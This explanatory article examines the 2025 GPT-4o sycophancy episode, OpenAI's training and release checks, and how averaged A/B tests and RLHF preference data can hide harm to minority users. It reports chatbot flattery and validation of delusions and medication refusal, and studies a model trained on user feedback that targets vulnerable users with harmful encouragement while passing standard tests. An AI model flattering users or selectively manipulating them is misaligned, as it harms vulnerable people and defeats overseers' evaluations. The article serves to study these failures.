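# The GPT-4o backlash: why users disagree about a chatbot's warmth, and why averages hide it

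## GPT-4o, warmth and sycophancy, and how a ChatGPT update is approved

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to what a user types. OpenAI periodically replaces the model with a newer one but keeps the product's name. From May 2024 to August 2025, the model most users talked to was GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, many people objected that they had lost a warmer, more companionable conversation partner, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, and a campaign to restore it, under the hashtag #keep4o, was still running late that year. The same warm manner had already caused OpenAI trouble in April 2025, when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that users in a small trial had seemed to like but the wider public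 found fawning.

### The model and its uses

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni". *Hello GPT-4o* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a single network that takes in text, sound, images and video, and produces text, sound and images. ChatGPT's older voice mode used three models in sequence. The first turned speech into text, the second wrote an answer, and the third read it aloud. The second model therefore could not detect the speaker's tone, and it could not laugh, sing or express emotion. GPT-4o replaced all three models, and the average wait for a spoken answer fell from 5.4 seconds with GPT-4 to about a third of a second.

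Reporters noticed GPT-4o's manner immediately. During the launch demonstration, it coached a researcher through an algebra problem and then complimented the researcher's outfit, in a voice that Fortune (2024) described as flirtatious-sounding. OpenAI also made the model available to free users, up to a message limit, so far more people encountered its way of speaking than if it had been limited to subscribers.

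GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and was in ChatGPT for 641 days in total, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. No other default had lasted as long, excluding the original ChatGPT model.

OpenAI kept retraining GPT-4o under the same name during those 451 days, and its *Model Release Notes* list the changes. In August 2024 the company released a version that, going by its experiments and by feedback, users "tend to prefer". OpenAI said it would have liked to explain exactly how the replies differed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. A September update improved how the model handled files and memory, and a November update made its writing more natural, at first for paying users. In January 2025 the model became better at mathematics and at reading images, and OpenAI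 noted that it was now a bit more enthusiastic with emoji. By 27 March it was using fewer emoji again, and OpenAI described it as "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". Daily users had by then seen several versions of GPT-4o with different manners, and the one that users mourned in August 2025 was not the one OpenAI had launched.

How much ChatGPT's manner mattered depends on what people were using it for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) automatically sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. Non-work messages grew from 53% of the total to more than 70%. In OpenAI's summary of the study, 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% gave ChatGPT a task, and 11% were a form of self-expression. The first category was growing, and users rated the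 answers highly.

Companionship and confiding look like minor uses in these figures. In the United Nations University (UNU) summary, 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role-play. OpenAI's researchers called the personal use "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

The share is small, but ChatGPT was handling over 2.5 billion messages a day, and 1.9% of that is more than 47 million. The share also doesn't show how many people sent those messages or how much they had come to rely on the answers. The categories overlap too, since somebody who asks whether to leave a job is seeking practical guidance and may also be hoping for encouragement. OpenAI came to give this use more weight. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said one of its biggest lessons was that people had begun to ask ChatGPT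 deeply personal questions, something the company had not seen as much a year earlier.

### Warmth and sycophancy

People who argue about GPT-4o tend to conflate warmth and sycophancy. Warmth is the degree to which a model's replies convey friendliness, care and good intent, regardless of the claims they contain. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's own interest.

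The first definition stays close to one in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), an experimental paper published in *Nature* in April. By its definition, a model is warmer the more its replies lead users "to infer positive intent", through signs of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. The idea comes from the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology that people judge strangers partly by whether they seem to intend to help or harm them. In text, the researchers looked for expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns such as "we", an informal register and validating language. A reply can signal trustworthiness, and so count as warm, even if it is false.

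An invented example shows that warmth and sycophancy can occur separately. A user wants to sell houseplants by monthly subscription. Each box will sell for $20 and cost $23 to fill and post. The user plans to quit a steady job on Friday and live on savings until the business grows, and asks ChatGPT for an opinion. Here are four possible replies.

| | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | "You've clearly put a lot of love into this, and the care cards are a lovely touch. I'd hate to see it eat your savings, though, and at these prices every box loses $3. Could you hold off on resigning until we've found a price that works?" | "Each box costs $23 and sells for $20. More subscribers will mean larger losses. Do not resign on the basis of this plan." |
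| Sycophantic | "Oh, I love this! You have such an eye for plants, and people are going to feel that in every box. Trust yourself and hand in your notice. I'm so excited for you!" | "The plan is sound. The price is competitive and subscriptions provide recurring revenue. Resigning on Friday is a reasonable next step." |

The two candid replies give the same advice, and a user who followed either would keep the job. The two sycophantic replies also agree with each other, and following either would cost the user money. The sycophantic reply at the bottom right has no gushing or exclamation marks, and its dry tone may even make it more persuasive. Someone who looked for sycophancy by searching for compliments would miss it.

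Warmth and sycophancy also differ in how a company can test for them. A reader can judge warmth from the reply alone, but judging sycophancy requires comparing the reply with the facts of the case. If the box cost $9 instead of $23, the dry endorsement at the bottom right would be fairly sensible advice, with no change to its wording. Detecting sycophancy therefore requires some knowledge of houseplants, prices, or the user's savings, which the user who asked the question often doesn't have.

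The boundary between warmth and sycophancy is not sharp. Validating language counts towards warmth in the *Nature* paper, but saying "your worry makes sense" can be kind or can endorse the worry, depending on what the worry is. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers do not define either term uniformly. They tested sycophancy narrowly, by whether a model goes along with a mistaken belief the user has stated, such as that the capital of France is London. In 2025 OpenAI used the word more broadly, for replies that validated doubts, fuelled anger or urged impulsive action, many of which cannot be checked against a correct answer.

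Warmth and sycophancy are separate in principle but may still often occur together in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warmer made it more likely to endorse users' errors, a result discussed further below. A company can build a model that is both warm and candid only if its training and testing methods can distinguish warm replies from sycophantic ones.

### How OpenAI made and approved an update in 2025

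OpenAI described its methods in some detail in May 2025, after the failed April update. This is the company's own account, and it is specific about the order of events but gives no weights or thresholds.

An update starts from a pre-trained base model, which has learned to continue text but has no settled way of talking to people. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trains the base model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. This shapes tone directly, because the model picks up the manner of the examples along with their content. But the people who choose the examples decide what a good tone is before any user has reacted to it. A tone that reads well in a single example may irritate users after months of daily conversation, or they may become too attached to it.

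The next step is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The scores come from several reward signals, each with its own weight. OpenAI says it tries to capture, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (its published document on how its models should behave), and whether users like them.

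The weights can decide whether a model flatters. Suppose, to keep it simple, that only two signals count, correctness C and the user's liking L, and that the total reward is

R = w·C + (1 − w)·L

where w is the weight on correctness. Give the cold, candid reply to the houseplant seller C = 1 and L = 0.4, and the warm, sycophantic one C = 0 and L = 0.9. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI's real formula is surely more complicated.) At w = 0.5 the candid reply wins by 0.70 to 0.45. At w = 0.25 it loses, 0.55 to 0.675. The two draw level at w = 1/3, and below that point training pushes the model towards flattery, though nobody at the company has asked for it. Now let the candid reply be a warm one, so that the user likes it better, say L = 0.6. The tipping point drops to about 0.23. In this toy case warmth protects candour, because the truth costs less approval when it comes kindly.

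What we can learn about tone from users' ratings depends on who gives them. In a remark discussed in the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that it matters whether the person judging a response also wrote the prompt, and that sycophancy probably results when they did. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect ratings from the person who wrote the prompt. The would-be houseplant seller, for example, rates the reply about their own business. A stranger with no stake in the plan might prefer the reply that mentions the $3.

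OpenAI reviews each candidate model before release. Staff run offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and treat the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. These tests are repeatable and can measure tone, but only the aspects somebody has written a test for. In spring 2025 no release test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance, meaning dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company, was not yet part of the release process.

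Experienced model designers also spend time talking to the candidate model. OpenAI informally calls this "vibe checks" and admits that it involves some judgement and taste. This step is the best suited to assessing tone, because a person can notice that a reply is slightly off before anyone has a name for the fault. But the testers know the Model Spec thoroughly, are at work, and are unlikely to be asking about a divorce late at night. Their verdict is also only an impression, which has to be weighed against percentages when OpenAI decides whether to release the model.

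Safety evaluations can stop a launch. In 2025 most of the blocking tests concerned direct harm by a malicious user, and OpenAI also checked answers in high-stakes situations such as questions about suicide or health. For the most powerful models it added tests for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tone could come up in a conversation about suicide, but none of these tests would flag the houseplant seller's question, which involves neither malice nor an emergency.

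The last step is a small A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while others stay on the old one. This is the only step in which ordinary people use the model for their own problems, and because they are assigned at random, OpenAI can reasonably attribute a difference between the groups to the new model. It compares the groups on aggregate metrics, single numbers that summarise everybody's reactions. These cover thumbs up and down, choices between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. With the August 2024 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI could establish that users preferred the new version but could not say what they preferred about it. The metrics also leave out what happens after the conversation ends, such as whether a user resigned.

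This process produces one default model. Users could already adjust its responses a little by writing custom instructions, but everyone else got the default. In April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can't capture every preference". By autumn 2026, about 1.2 billion people used it each week, according to the Polish trade site Press.pl.

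Some ChatGPT users want quick help with spreadsheets and others want company, and often the same person wants each at different times. A manner that steadies one user may encourage another in a bad plan, and both may press thumbs up. It is hard for OpenAI to choose a manner for all of them and to find out from the evidence it collects whom that choice has hurt.

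## April 2025: a version of GPT-4o that testers liked and the public rejected

On 27 March 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that its staff called GG. Within five weeks it had replaced GG with a version called HH, withdrawn HH and brought GG back. OpenAI explained these changes in blog posts on 29 April and 2 May. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later reconstructed the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

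### How OpenAI chose HH

Engineers had built many candidates for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe meant to improve science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. OpenAI used scores on intelligence and safety tests to choose a handful, which it then A/B tested with samples of users. One candidate, called HH, stood out. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily.

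Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, a controversial step among researchers who cared more about impressive demonstrations. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check and thought HH was off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users too much. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem as sycophancy. The same eagerness may have improved HH's A/B test results, since a model that tries to prolong conversations will probably do well on return rate.

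OpenAI released HH anyway, beginning on Thursday 24 April and finishing on Friday. In the release notes, it mentioned better memory and problem-solving and called the changes to the model's manner "subtle". Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". But he was already conceding that the model "glazes too much", slang for gushing praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), whose first report on the update dates from 26 April.

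### Four days in public

Users posted examples all weekend. One told ChatGPT that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and it replied, "That's incredibly powerful" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*). The writer Tim Urban pasted in chapters of a manuscript and came away feeling like Mark Twain. The model told someone who asked about a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*, 2025).

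Some of these prompts were written to provoke a bad answer. The cereal café was a joke, and one user pretended to have an eating disorder to see whether ChatGPT would supply affirmations for it, which it did, according to the article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* Such exchanges are good evidence of what HH would say when pushed, but not of how often it said such things to people who weren't testing it.

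On Sunday 27 April Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he said parts of it were very good. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the two prompts in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to be warm and honest and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

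OpenAI confirmed that the "vibe" phrase in the original system message did not cause the flattery, and that the new prompt was a stopgap while it rolled back the model. Willison later added this as a correction. For a day or so the old wording had seemed to be the cause, because Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, had said that the original message had unintended effects. Training had put the flattery into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that prompting alone could not easily remove it.

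The rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours, reaching free users before paying ones.

### The fault in training

In its 29 April post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its 2 May post said that HH combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment and did not say what the primary signal measured.

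It may seem odd that several harmless changes could add up to a harmful one, but the toy formula for the houseplant seller shows how it can happen. With equal weight on correctness and liking, the cold, candid reply scored 0.70 and the warm, sycophantic one 0.45. Suppose OpenAI adds a thumbs score that takes a quarter of the total weight, and that users' thumbs are worth 0.3 to the candid reply and 0.9 to the flattering one. Suppose also that a better memory lets the model tailor its praise to this particular seller, which lifts the flattering reply's liking and thumbs scores to 1. (All the numbers are again invented.)

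| Training set-up | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Old signals only | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Thumbs score added | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Better memory added | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Both added | 0.60 | 0.63 |

In a test of either change alone, the candid reply would still win. With both changes, training favours flattery, even though the balance between correctness and the older measure of liking is the same. The role of memory here is an assumption, because OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

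In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), a researcher outside OpenAI who writes about training methods, guessed that the company had trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had used its predictions as rewards. Reinforcement learning tends to optimize most strongly for whichever reward is easiest to raise, and flattery is an easy way to raise this one. Lambert also wondered who regularly presses thumbs up. People press thumbs down when an answer frustrates them, but their reason for pressing thumbs up is less clear, so the users who do may differ from those who don't.

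Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the ratings this way before, after collecting them for a couple of years. But the 29 April post describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of training, so the new step in HH may have been giving the ratings their own reward signal.

### Why the checks did not stop it

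The offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though the risk was known. OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against flattering users, and its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries pointed out. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the company's frankness about the gap and hoped it would write a test for every goal in the Spec.

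OpenAI and the Times give different accounts of the vibe check. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, that some expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and that some said the model "felt" slightly off. In the Times account, Model Behavior had identified the sycophancy and was discussing it on Slack. Both could be true if OpenAI was summarising the views of a wider group of testers. But if the Times has the sequence right, OpenAI's leaders had a more definite warning than the company's post suggests, and a specific complaint about flattery is harder to overrule than a feeling of unease.

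OpenAI launched HH despite the expert testers' doubts because of positive signals from users who had tried it, and a week later described this as "the wrong call". Lambert found the mistake understandable. Researchers spend their careers raising measurable scores, and a release involves something like hundreds of them, so it is easy to suppose that they cover everything. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, was much harsher in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), arguing that OpenAI should at minimum have found out why the model felt off before launching it, and that the expert testers should have something close to a veto.

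People also disagreed about motive. Nolan thought OpenAI had probably been optimising for how much people use the product. Lambert reported that many respected people in AI believed the change was deliberate, but he attributed it to a training and evaluation error and said the people who train models' behaviour weren't thinking about user retention at all. The dispute matters less than it seems because, according to the Times, OpenAI was comparing candidate models partly by how often users came back. That comparison would favour a clingy model even if the trainers had no interest in retention.

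### Why test users approved and others objected

Users in the A/B test liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users later hated it. Neither group was necessarily wrong. OpenAI picked its test users at random, while the people who complained on X chose to speak up, and many were judging a weekend's worth of replies together. The test could have correctly measured the average user's preference and still missed a minority who strongly disliked the new manner.

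Kelsey Piper, then a writer at Vox, compared the episode to New Coke, the sweeter recipe that won taste tests but provoked a public revolt when Coca-Cola introduced it in 1985. Piper suggested that a more flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. If so, the same person could sincerely approve of the answers at first and complain about them days later. The Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman described having both reactions in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025). ChatGPT called an outline "amazing" and "a game-changer", which felt good until Goldman began to wonder whether it would ever say that an idea was second-rate.

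OpenAI did not publish the A/B results or say how many users disliked HH. It did say that its own monitoring over the weekend, including user feedback, had convinced it by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as expected, so the decision to roll HH back did not rest on viral screenshots alone. We can't tell from the evidence how many people enjoyed HH, said nothing and noticed only that ChatGPT had become a little less enthusiastic on Tuesday.

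### The return of GG

The rollback restored GG, a version that OpenAI did not consider free of the problem. Altman had complained about the last "couple" of updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the versions before it, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further. It made GG the default again for hundreds of millions of users a day and told the public that they now had a version with "more balanced" behaviour, which was true compared with HH.

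OpenAI's release notes list only one more change to GPT-4o before GPT-5 arrived, a May adjustment related to image generation. So the GPT-4o that many users grew attached to over the summer, and missed in August, was very likely GG or something close to it. Reports that it had encouraged users' delusions followed later in the year, as did lawsuits.

### What OpenAI promised

The 29 April post promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight when using feedback, to steer training and system prompts away from sycophancy, and to let users choose among several default personalities. It also raised the idea of "democratic" feedback on how ChatGPT should behave. The commitments of 2 May concerned the release process:

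- OpenAI would formally treat personality, hallucination, deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch. It would block on qualitative signals or rough measurements even when A/B results looked good.
- Vibe checks and other interactive testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Sycophancy evaluations would become part of the release process, and OpenAI would improve its offline tests, its A/B experiments and its checks against the Model Spec.
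- Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase, so that OpenAI could hear from people who wanted to give direct feedback.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The commitment to block launches addresses the April decision most directly, since it would allow doubts about HH to override its test results. Someone at OpenAI would still have to decide how much doubt is enough. Mowshowitz noticed a larger omission, which was that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. It had added checks for flattery but could still train on these ratings, which it says can favour agreeable answers.

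New checks may also miss subtler flattery. Adler told Goldman that a company trying to train sycophancy out of a model might instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". Sanmi Koyejo, who studies trustworthy AI at Stanford, expected that fully fixing the problem would require substantial changes in how companies develop and train models.

Outsiders could check few of the promises. Georgetown Law noted at the end of July that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The release notes offer a little evidence on communication. The entries for GG and HH list no limitations, whereas a June 2025 entry for ChatGPT's voice mode mentions odd variations in pitch and stray sounds resembling adverts.

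In August OpenAI also moved Model Behavior, the team that had objected to HH. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that the team's roughly 14 researchers would join Post Training, the larger group that refines models after their initial training, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report. The move could give people who are attentive to tone more influence while a model is still in training, but they now reported to the head of the group whose models they might need to criticise.

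## How an average can hide a split among users

When OpenAI A/B tested HH, users on average liked it and came back more often. Both findings can be correct even if most users liked the new version less and some were worse off for using it. Averaging can hide the same kind of split in the training that comes before the test and in the thumbs ratings that feed into both.

### What goes into an average effect

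The effect of a new version on one person is the difference between how they behave with it and how they would have behaved with the old one. Nobody can observe this, because each user gets only one version at a time. As *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018) explains, an A/B test gives a fair estimate of the average effect across all users, but the effects on individuals remain unknown.

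If users fall into groups that react differently, the average effect is a weighted sum:

average effect = Σ (share of users in group g × effect on group g)

*Should I Stop or Should I Go* (2023), a paper on stopping experiments that do harm, notes that one treatment may hurt some people, help others and have no effect on the rest. Very different mixes of harm and benefit can produce the same average effect.

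Here is an invented test of a warmer ChatGPT, in which the company measures how often people return each day.

| Group (all figures invented) | Share of users | Change in return rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoy the new manner | 30% | +6 points | +1.80 |
| Find it a little tiresome | 65% | −1 point | −0.65 |
| Vulnerable, and becoming dependent | 5% | +10 points | +0.50 |
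| Everyone | 100% | | +1.65 |

The company releases the new version because the average is positive, although about two-thirds of users like it less. The vulnerable users account for 30% of the measured gain, and they are coming back because they find it harder to stay away. If they became more dependent, the average would rise further.

A larger test would not correct this. With 100,000 users on each version and about half of them returning on a given day, the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) is roughly 0.22 points. The measured gain is more than seven times that, so the company can be almost certain that the average went up. It could also easily detect a 10-point change among the 5,000 vulnerable users on each version, but only if it knew which users they were.

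Users sometimes give high ratings to conversations that may have harmed them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received thumbs up more often than the baseline. Ratings were also above the baseline where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below it where users had acted on Claude's words or judgements in ways that seemed to go against their values. These users often expressed regret. People may therefore rate a harmful conversation highly until they notice the harm. The study is observational, so it doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

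### Why a small test misses rare harm

A company could count signs of harm directly, but the serious ones are rare. Sharma and colleagues found the most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

Suppose that 0.15% of users normally show signs of emotional reliance, which is close to a figure OpenAI later published, and that a new version raises the rate by a fifth. In a test with 100,000 users on each version, we would expect 150 cases with the old version and 180 with the new one. The standard error of the gap is about √(150 + 180), or 18 cases, so the gap of 30 is about 1.7 standard errors. Analysts usually want at least 1.96 before they treat a difference as real, so they would probably report no significant change.

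A test of this size would detect a real 20% rise only about 38% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the company would need nearly 290,000 users on each version. OpenAI reported 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in September 2025, so the same rise across the whole service would affect about 210,000 more people each week.

Standard tests can also miss rare harm because a model may behave badly only with certain people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-style feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about harmful urges such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their backgrounds and encouraged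 their urges, but still gave everyone else sensible advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers had written the vulnerable users' backgrounds to suggest gullibility or overdependence, which made these users easier to spot, but they report that the result held without this hint. They did not test real people, but the experiment suggests that a split among users need not come from differences in taste. Training on feedback can produce a model that treats users differently, and its average behaviour is then a poor guide to how it treats a small group of them.

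### Turning a narrow majority into a rule

An A/B test with uneven effects at least leaves the model unchanged. Training on people's preferences can build the majority's choice into it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores that steer training come from a reward model, which learns to predict people's choices between pairs of replies. The usual method of scoring, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

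P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out, this implicitly assumes that all raters have the same underlying preferences.

Now suppose 55% of raters choose a warm reply and 45% a cooler one. The reward model can fit these votes by scoring the warm reply 0.2 higher, since 1 / (1 + e^−0.2) is about 0.55. It would learn the same gap whether all the raters leaned slightly towards warmth or two groups had strong, opposite preferences.

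How much this small gap changes the chatbot depends on how strongly training pushes it toward higher-scoring replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard result for the ideal outcome of training: the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of the push. If the chatbot starts out giving warm and cool replies equally often, the formula gives the following result.

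| Strength of optimisation (β) | Share of warm replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

A company can get a similar result without further training by having the chatbot write ten drafts and send the one that scores highest. At least one draft will almost always be warm, so 99.9% of users will get a warm reply. During training, developers normally add a penalty that keeps the model close to the original. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without this penalty, the chatbot would always give the top-scoring reply, which is known as preference collapse. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) found that the penalty can also cause collapse when the original model already favours one reply by 99 to 1, because the trained model inherits that bias.

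If the chatbot gave warm replies at random 55% of the time to match the vote, a user would get the manner they preferred only 50.5% of the time (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45), compared with 55% if every reply were warm. This is true even though matching the vote may seem fairer. Varying the manner helps only when replies are matched to each user's preference, and a pooled reward model has no information about who is asking.

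### Votes without intensity

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, first worked out in general what a reward model learns from such mixed data. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the training data, such as a rater's identity, mood or income, or the instructions the rater was following. They proved that standard preference learning ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the average probability that raters prefer it to another reply.

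Their main example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would slightly rather read about something other than Pell Grants, the federal aid for low-income students. Poorer students badly need to know about the grants. The majority's mild preference outweighs this need in the comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, even though mentioning them would do more good on average.

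Warmth could produce the same problem. Suppose the 55% like the warm reply one point more than the other reply, while the 45% like it five points less. On average, the warm reply is worse by 1.7 points. If instead the 55% like it five points more and the 45% like it one point less, it is better by 2.3 points. If raters pick the reply they like more, the vote is 55 to 45 in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, even unlimited comparisons are not enough to recover how much people like a reply on average.

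But giving more weight to strong feelings has risks too. The researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Some of the people most attached to a flattering chatbot may be the ones it is harming.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the chatbot without a separate reward model, also ranks replies by Borda count. This can favour a compromise that hardly anyone wants. For example, suppose one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary wins, although both of the others have a higher average score. The ranking can also depend on which replies the company includes in the comparison data. In another of the paper's examples,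 raising a third reply's share of that data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, although no rater has changed their mind.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes RLHF as fitting the preferences of a single "mythical user". It measures the resulting loss by dividing the best average satisfaction any chatbot could achieve by the average satisfaction the trained one delivers. The paper assumes that people with weak preferences choose less consistently, so comparisons carry some information about intensity. Even so, some loss is unavoidable if each user gives only one comparison. If a user with the strongest possible preference picks their favourite about 99% of the time, every method has a worst case in which the best achievable satisfaction can be 2.5 times what it delivers. RLHF can do much worse, particularly when training must stay close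 to the original model. These worst-case results do not measure how much satisfaction ChatGPT's users actually lost.

Shapira and colleagues applied the mathematics to sycophancy and found that training makes a chatbot more likely to endorse users' false beliefs when endorsing replies tend to score higher than corrections. Stronger optimisation can amplify even a slight preference among raters for hearing that they are right. It has little effect when the original model almost always gives the same answer whatever the user believes, because there are few endorsing replies to reinforce. In their experiments, endorsing replies often scored higher, and this shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

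### Who is missing from thumbs data

All of these examples assume that raters resemble users. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had added as a reward signal for HH, come only from people who choose to press a button.

For *Constraining Participation* (2024), Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. The sample was mostly young and male, and the researchers do not present it as representative. Daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings. Of the 78 respondents who had given no feedback of any kind through ChatGPT, about a third did not know that they could. Users could not revise a rating later, so a thumbs up would still count as praise even if the user went on to lose their savings by following the advice.

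The data also leave out people who have stopped using ChatGPT, including those who left because of its manner, and people affected by a conversation they took no part in, such as the seller's spouse.

People who give ratings tend to be very pleased or very annoyed. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite a deployed chatbot whose ratings implied that 34% of its answers were satisfactory, while a corrected estimate gave 83%. They simulated biased ratings on a public dataset, and the plain average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction, like the group formula, is a weighted sum. It sorts conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic and weights the topics by how often people discuss them rather than how often they rate them. Given rough prior information about how often users press each button,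 its error was 4 to 13 points. Without that information, similar methods were off by 22 to 33 points. Even a perfect correction would only estimate how many users were satisfied, and a satisfied user may have received bad advice.

Ratings also depend on when users give them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in a live product, reports that users often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when there is a lot of thanking and flattery, but seldom for a clarifying question, even a useful one. The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down also varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score well by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply. After a failed experiment, the team stopped using these signals directly in reinforcement learning and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate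 replies.

### Looking for the split

The obvious remedy is to report effects by group. *Concise Summarization of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Using Total Variation Regularized Regression* (2016) gives an example in which a change's effect on Android devices dipped sharply in the second week, a problem that a breakdown by device can reveal. In *A Systematic Paradigm for Detecting, Surfacing, and Characterizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects (HTE)*, Cai and Wang (2022) write that experimenters at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, often compared users by country, age, gender and platform. Cai and Wang thought this was cumbersome and prone to the experimenters' biases.

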